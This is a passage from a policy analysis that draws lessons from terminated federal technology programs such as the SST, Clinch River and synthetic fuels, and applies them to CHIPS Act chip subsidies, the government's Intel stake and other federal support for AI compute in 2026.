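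**New people in power** matter most when they can act alone. Jack Schwartz could cut DARPA's AI research within months of arriving, and Howard Lutnick could declare Natcast's agreement void by letter. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 needed Clinton's signature and got much less than they wanted. A National Academies study attributes the disappointing results of the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter plans to stimulate industrial innovation to political changes. That explanation fits programs that depend on one president's enthusiasm, but not Clinch River, which continued under a president who opposed it and ended under one who supported it.

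Programs were easier to end when closing them cost less than finishing them. Closing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation cost little because most of its money was still uncommitted. Repaying the SST's manufacturers and airlines cost about $144 million, less than the lowest estimate for finishing the prototypes. Closing Clinch River would cost perhaps $500 million, but finishing it would have cost several times that.

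Procedure was at least as important. Opponents of the SST won after they got a separate vote on it, and opponents of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation won after the House let them offer an amendment. DARPA, NSF and the Commerce Department ended programs without needing a vote.

Of the six conditions, an easy way to end a program seems to explain the timing best. Economists had doubted the SST since 1963 and Clinch River since the 1970s. Shortly before a program ended, its opponents had usually gained either a vote they could win or an official who could end it without one. The other conditions explain why so few people opposed the terminations.

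### What the survivors show

All of these programs ended, which makes them a poor sample for finding causes. A condition can be present in every case and still have no effect, if it is just as common among programs that continue.

McNicol's weapons data show how much difference it can make to include completed programs. Cost per unit had risen by at least half in ten of the 25 cancelled programs for which he could estimate cost growth, or 40 percent, and in 43 of 156 completed programs, or 28 percent. A study of only the cancelled programs could therefore overstate the role of rising costs in cancellation.

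If those shares held for all 312 programs, the government cancelled about 25 percent of those with high cost growth and 16 percent of the others. High cost growth therefore made cancellation more likely, but most programs that had it survived. The true gap may be wider, since the last cost report before a cancellation often leaves out increases that were still to come.

No similar database exists for civilian technology projects, but some projects that avoided termination are well known. The space shuttle never became the cheap, frequent transport NASA had promised, but it flew from 1981 to 2011. Cohen said in 1991 that its cost overruns had taken money from space science, and that researchers had learned to protect themselves by making a project so large that "it becomes a monster in its own right".

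Programs that faced the same Congress sometimes had different fates. The Republicans who ended the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service in 1995 had also wanted to close the Geological Survey, which is still operating. The change of party in Congress therefore cannot explain why only the Survey remained a separate agency.

The closest comparison is between two projects Congress voted on in 1993. In June the House kept the space station by one vote, 216 to 215. In October Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. Both projects were far over their original budgets, their supporters could no longer cite the Cold War, and members who wanted to cut the deficit opposed them. But the station had contractors in many states and partners in Europe, Japan and Canada, and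 Clinton was bringing in Russia. Most of the collider's construction jobs were in Texas, and most of the foreign money its supporters had promised had not arrived.

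## What this implies for compute and AI industrial policy

Contracts in many states helped the space station survive in 1993, and federal support for chips has similar protection. Companies have announced chip projects in 30 states since the CHIPS Act passed. Direct federal support for compute (the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models) is newer, smaller and usually easier to end.

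### What Washington backs at the end of 2026

The best-known program pays companies to build chip factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for it. By July 2026, the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO. The department pays when a company reaches a milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. By April 2026 it had paid $13.1 billion, including $7.9 billion to Intel under special terms. The other companies had received only about 22 percent of their awards. The last milestone is due in 2033, after two more presidential elections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

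The investment tax credit for chip factories may cost the government more than the direct awards. It covers 35 percent of the cost of building and equipping a factory, up from 25 percent before the 2025 tax law, if construction starts by December 31, 2026. Any company that meets the law's conditions can claim it, and the total is uncapped. For the first phase of Micron's New York complex alone, the credit could be worth about $16 billion, as Weiner reported in *Trump's Big Bill Boosts Micron's Tax Break for Chip Plants*. Micron's direct award for all its projects is about $6.4 billion. Companies have announced more than $825 billion of chip investment since the CHIPS Act passed, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24. If half of that qualified at the full rate, the credit would cost more than $140 billion.

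The government also owns shares in some of the companies it funds. It took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel in August 2025. In 2026 USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth $277 million in return for a grant of the same size. In return for a $1.3 billion loan, the company also gave the government rights to buy more shares. Crucible Metals and Vulcan Elements also gave the government shares in return for their awards.

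NSF started the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 as a pilot to give scientists computing power. It used computing time from federal agencies and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the pilot a year later, but NSF kept it going. Congress had ordered a plan for such a resource in 2020 but had not passed a law to make it permanent by the end of 2025.

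Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. An executive order cannot provide money, but the 2025 tax law had already given the department $150 million for AI models built on the laboratories' data. The department must commit that money by September 30, 2026.

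Help for commercial data centers is mostly indirect. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private data centers and power plants. That November it lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. When Trump put a 25 percent duty on advanced computing chips in January 2026, he exempted chips for American data centers, according to CCIA, a computer industry group. On December 1, Congress passed a law to speed up permits. A technology trade association welcomed it in Janae Washington's *Final Passage of BAAJA is a Major Win for American Economic Competitiveness* (2026). In the version described by the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), one lead agency decides how much environmental review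 a project needs, and the others must accept its decision.

### Intel's amended award

Intel won a $7.9 billion factory award in November 2024, to be paid as it met milestones in six projects. In August 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the remaining milestones. It would instead count the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs, which Intel had already done. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. The government received Intel shares in return for this award and $3.2 billion from a Pentagon program for secure chips. Of the combined amount, $8.9 billion was still unpaid.

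Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit show how the department got the deal. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes, according to which a department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Directors found the proposed terms unattractive, according to the board's minutes, but approved the deal two days later. The shareholder calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the money. Both accounts could be true, since Intel needed the money and the department controlled when it arrived. A federal judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

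The government's investment in Intel has done well so far. It acquired 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, and four months later Nvidia completed a purchase at $23.28. The government's stake was worth about $61 billion by June 22, 2026. By November 6 it had fallen to about $24 billion, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, which was still 2.75 times the original price.

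The public gave up some control in exchange. Under the original agreement, the department could withhold money from a factory that fell behind and recover earlier payments if Intel never finished it. Intel has since said it may cancel its delayed Ohio factory if it cannot find enough customers, and the department can no longer use the award to prevent that. The government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business, but not if it cancels a factory.

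In 27 of the first 40 projects, companies instead agreed to share profits above a set level with the government. GAO explains that the aim was to get honest forecasts, because a company that understated its expected profits to win a larger award might have to pay some of them back. A shareholding is a poor way to get honest forecasts, because Intel's share price depends on the whole company and on investors' enthusiasm for AI, and it can triple without any funded factory opening.

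### Who could end each kind of support

| Support | What could remove its rationale | Likely defenders | Who could end it without Congress | What the government would still owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory awards | Too many factories, or less fear for Taiwan's | 24 companies, their states, the Pentagon | Commerce Department, if it found legal grounds | Up to about $18 billion as companies meet milestones |
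| Investment credit | The same | Chip makers and their customers, senators of both parties | Nobody; it lapses for new projects at the end of 2026 | Credits for factories begun in time |
| Equity stakes | Intel no longer needs support | The president, while the shares are up | The administration, by selling; a court, by voiding the deal | Nothing |
| National AI Research Resource | Cheap commercial computing | Universities | NSF | Signed awards |
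| Genesis Mission | Companies offer better tools | National laboratories | The president | Signed contracts |
| Energy loans and federal sites | Data centers need less power | Utilities, technology companies | Energy Department, for new deals | Signed loans, guarantees and leases |
| Tariff exemption | Enough chips made at home | Data center owners | The president | Nothing |

Support for researchers has the least money and the weakest legal protection, although private markets are least likely to provide it. The pilot's survival after Trump revoked the order behind it shows that a small program can outlast its legal basis if nobody objects to it, but the pilot could also disappear as quietly as Strategic Computing did.

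The semiconductor tax credit will end if Congress does nothing, though it has the strongest defenders. In May the SIA's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026) reported that 18 business groups, including ones for AI and cloud computing, wanted Congress to extend the credit and widen it to chip design. The leaders of both parties on the Senate Finance Committee reaffirmed their support in August, according to SEMI (2026), which represents makers of chip equipment and materials. On November 19 John Cornyn of Texas, where Samsung has factories, and Mark Kelly of Arizona, where TSMC has factories, introduced a bill to extend the credit for five years. The bill will die if Congress does not pass it by January 3, when the current Congress ends, though the next one could restore the credit.

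In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a Cato Institute post, Michel (2026) argues that letting the credit expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidizing data centers. He is right about the procedure, but the link to data centers is looser than he suggests, because the credit goes to factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment, and those chips also go into cars, phones and weapons. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* targets a more direct benefit, a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment at once. Ending that rule would take a new law.

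### A price guarantee for computing

Some future program may promise to support the price of computing, as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation did for fuel. In this invented example, a company plans a $6 billion data center with 100,000 AI chips that will be useful for five years. It expects to rent out each chip for 7,000 hours a year, or 700 million chip-hours in all, at $3 an hour. Electricity, staff and other running costs come to 60 cents an hour. At that price, the company has $1.68 billion a year left after running costs, or $8.4 billion over five years, for a profit of $2.4 billion after paying for the data center.

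The lenders worry that the rental price of the chips will fall, so the government promises to pay the difference if it drops below $3 an hour. A year after the data center opens, a better chip reaches the market and the price of the old ones halves to $1.50. The government now owes $1.50 on each of 700 million hours, or $1.05 billion a year.

Without any help, the company would clear only $630 million in each of the last four years. It would recover only $4.2 billion of its $6 billion. The table compares that outcome with four kinds of federal promise.

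| Federal promise | Government pays above market price | Company's result over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Loses $1.8 billion |
| $3 floor for all five years | $4.2 billion | Gains $2.4 billion |
| The same floor, with payments capped at $3 billion | $3.0 billion | Gains $1.2 billion |
| Floor that starts at $3 and drops 60 cents a year | $0.84 billion | Loses $0.96 billion |
| Purchase of half the hours at $3 for five years | $2.1 billion | Gains $0.3 billion |

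The flat floor costs the government $4.2 billion to prevent a loss of $1.8 billion, because it protects the company's expected profit as well as its investment. The falling floor splits the loss almost evenly. Lenders would like it less, but it would still give them some protection in the years when the loan is largest. Only the purchase gives the government any computing capacity, which it could pass on to researchers or the military.

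If Congress repealed the program as soon as the price halved, new contracts would stop, but the government would still owe everything in the table. It could avoid much of that cost only if the contract let it terminate for convenience, in which case lenders would have given the guarantee little weight from the start.

A fall in the price of computing would also cost the government more than the fall in oil prices did. Most synthetic fuel companies gave up before building anything, so the guarantees cost little. Data centers can open within a year or two, so more of them would be running and collecting payments when the price dropped. The drop in oil prices surprised most forecasters, but AI chips are expected to lose value as better ones appear, though shortages can delay this. A price floor that stays flat for five years is therefore likely to cost money even if the AI industry does well.

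### Synthetic fuels, SEMATECH or neither

The synthetic fuels program paid for products that few buyers wanted at a price that covered their cost. AI has far more private investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, about ten times what Congress provided for chip factories over several years. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year earlier. TSMC has reportedly moved up the opening of its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027, which an executive attributed to demand from AI customers.

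But that demand could fall quickly. Intel's shares lost 60 percent of their value between June 22 and November 6, 2026, and Phillips puts the combined loss for Intel, Arm and Marvell at about $890 billion. Share prices reflect expectations, and Intel's data center revenue had risen 78 percent in its latest quarter. Still, companies that build with borrowed money or by selling high-priced shares may have to slow down when investors lose confidence, as the synthetic fuel sponsors did when oil got cheaper.

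SEMATECH is a closer financial match for today's chip makers. By the mid-1990s its members could pay for the work themselves, and most AI and chip companies that receive federal help today are in at least as strong a position. Unlike SEMATECH's members, who gave up their subsidy when business was good, today's recipients are asking for a longer and broader one.

The main argument for the factories is about where chips are made, which neither case covers. The United States had about 37 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 1990 and about 10 percent in 2022. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off advanced chips however profitable the industry was. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from a think tank that favors industrial policy, cites a forecast that the American share of the most advanced logic chips will reach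 28 percent by 2032, from almost nothing in 2022. If that happens, the security argument for further subsidies will weaken but not disappear, because a factory that closes after its subsidy ends no longer protects the chip supply.

Military need alone also justifies only a smaller program than the present one. The Pentagon needs a dependable supply of certain chips, and Congress set aside $3.5 billion for this. But weapons and intelligence agencies use a small share of the chips the country buys. Most of the subsidy must therefore be justified by the broader economy's dependence on foreign factories, which is a real risk but harder to measure.

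While demand for AI is strong, critics of subsidies can say that companies would have built anyway, as they said about the ATP. If demand collapses, they can say that the government is paying for capacity nobody needs, as they said about synthetic fuel. Supporters of subsidies for chip factories can answer both objections, since companies can meet strong demand from Taiwan and would respond to weak demand by closing the most expensive plants first, many of them American. Subsidies for commercial data centers are harder to defend, because companies already build many of them in the United States and their chips are out of date within a few years. The case is better for helping researchers who cannot pay commercial prices for computing, the group that NSFNET served.

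### When promises are too easy to break

In most of this history, the problem has been that programs are hard to end, but companies deciding whether to build a factory worry that support will end too soon. A chip factory takes years to plan and build, and the money arrives in stages, so a company has to judge whether the government will still be paying at the end.

Hazard rates give a rough estimate of what this doubt costs. Suppose the government promises a company $1 billion in five yearly payments. If the promise has the same yearly risk of being canceled that Lewis found for federal agencies, 3.9 percent, the company can expect to receive about $890 million. At a 10 percent risk, it can expect about $740 million, and the government would have to promise almost $1.36 billion to offer the same incentive as a guaranteed $1 billion. At 20 percent, the government would have to promise nearly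 $1.9 billion. An administration that breaks agreements to save money can therefore make later agreements more expensive.

Companies respond to doubt about federal funding. In January 2024 TSMC delayed its second Arizona factory by at least a year, citing uncertainty about federal money as one reason. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the CHIPS Act to pass before submitting construction plans for a new factory in New York. Bosch signed preliminary terms for an award in December 2024 but didn't receive a final agreement until June or July 2026. These delays came from slow decisions rather than broken promises, and other delays came from labor shortages and weak demand, so the evidence shows only that companies pay attention to whether the money will come.

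The CHIPS Act provides more recent evidence on broken promises. In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to abolish it, and that June Lutnick said that awards worth 4 percent or less of a project's cost looked more appropriate. Most were worth far more, including Samsung's at 12.8 percent. In March, TSMC had announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which brought its award below 4 percent of its planned investment. Micron got below 4 percent by raising its planned investment later in June, and it received another $275 million. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no factory award that the government had publicly withdrawn or cut. The administration can argue that it got more investment for about the same money. But its cancellation of Natcast's agreement and its pressure on Intel gave every other recipient reason to wonder whether its own award was safe. Intel told investors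 in August 2025 that courts, Congress or the administration could later void its new deal.

Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, calls the tax credit the CHIPS Act's most effective provision, and part of its value is that no official can cancel it by letter. He argues that a long extension would attract more factories than a high rate for a short time, since choosing a site, getting permits and building take years. Intel stood to collect a great deal from the credit, but his reasoning fits the arithmetic above. Congress could probably get as much building from a lower rate that companies trusted to last as from a 35 percent rate with a deadline every few years.

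A complete guarantee against cancellation would also be a mistake. Clinch River's supporters sought one in 1983 through a plan that would have required no further votes and committed taxpayers to a reactor the country did not need. The 1985 law that closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation is a better model because it stopped new awards immediately but left signed ones in place. A program built on that rule lets a new Congress or president change direction without destroying trust in the government's contracts.

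### Designing the exit

Reformers often propose sunsets, and the chip credit tests whether they work when the recipients are rich and well organized. So far the deadline has mostly changed when companies build and lobby. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) announced that Trump broke ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in early December, weeks before the cutoff, though strong demand may explain the date equally well. An end date is more likely to hold if Congress also decides in advance what evidence would justify an extension, such as the share of advanced chips made in the country. Otherwise Congress will end up relying on the companies' own forecasts.

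Matched funding helped at SEMATECH, where members who put in their own money had reason to complain about a useless factory. It failed at Clinch River and on the supersonic airliner because Congress covered the private share when costs rose. A good rule for AI projects would be to fix the federal amount in dollars, so that the company pays for any overrun. The chip awards already do something close to this, since each has a maximum and the companies pay most of the cost. Matching is less useful for telling whether a subsidy was needed. A company that puts up 96 percent of the money is clearly committed to the project, but it might well have paid for all of it without the subsidy.

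Declining subsidies have the best record of the proposals, though that record rests mainly on one case. NSF's grants to regional networks shrank to nothing over four years, and the networks found other money because they had paying users. Computing vouchers for universities could work the same way for well-funded laboratories. The approach would probably fail for small colleges, which may never be able to afford commercial prices, and Congress would have to decide whether to support those colleges permanently. If it does, calling the program temporary would only lead to a crisis every few years.

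Learning goals suit the more experimental programs. Because the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a production target, it got little credit for what was learned at the Cool Water plant. The Genesis Mission could easily repeat the mistake by counting chips installed or models trained. The mission would be easier to judge by whether scientists in a few chosen fields get results faster than similar groups without the platform. Someone would have to choose the comparison groups before the money went out, because a comparison made afterward would have the same problems as the studies of the ATP.

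Independent review has often produced good advice that had no effect. Nixon went ahead with the supersonic airliner despite two critical reviews, and the Commerce Department let the chip program's advisory committee lapse just as the program was changing course. Reviews would matter more if the law required that they be published and that each chamber of Congress then hold a standalone vote on whether to make new awards. Opponents of the supersonic airliner won only after they got such a vote. A program's supporters would have reason to resist this, since its funding would no longer be protected inside a large spending bill, but awards already signed would not depend on the result.

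Equity stakes need a different kind of exit because shares never expire. The Treasury finished selling the General Motors stock from its 2009 rescue in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion, but it had always said it wanted to get out. Trump, by contrast, has boasted about the Intel stake, telling an interviewer in July 2026, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." By November the stake had lost three-fifths of its peak value, and an official who had waited for a better price would have been as wrong as any other investor who did. Congress could take the decision about when to sell away from the administration by requiring it to sell a fixed number of shares each quarter. Selling the Intel stake over three years would mean selling about 36 million shares a quarter, worth about $2 billion at November's price. The government would not get the highest price, but it would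 stop being the largest shareholder of a company whose competitors it regulates and funds.
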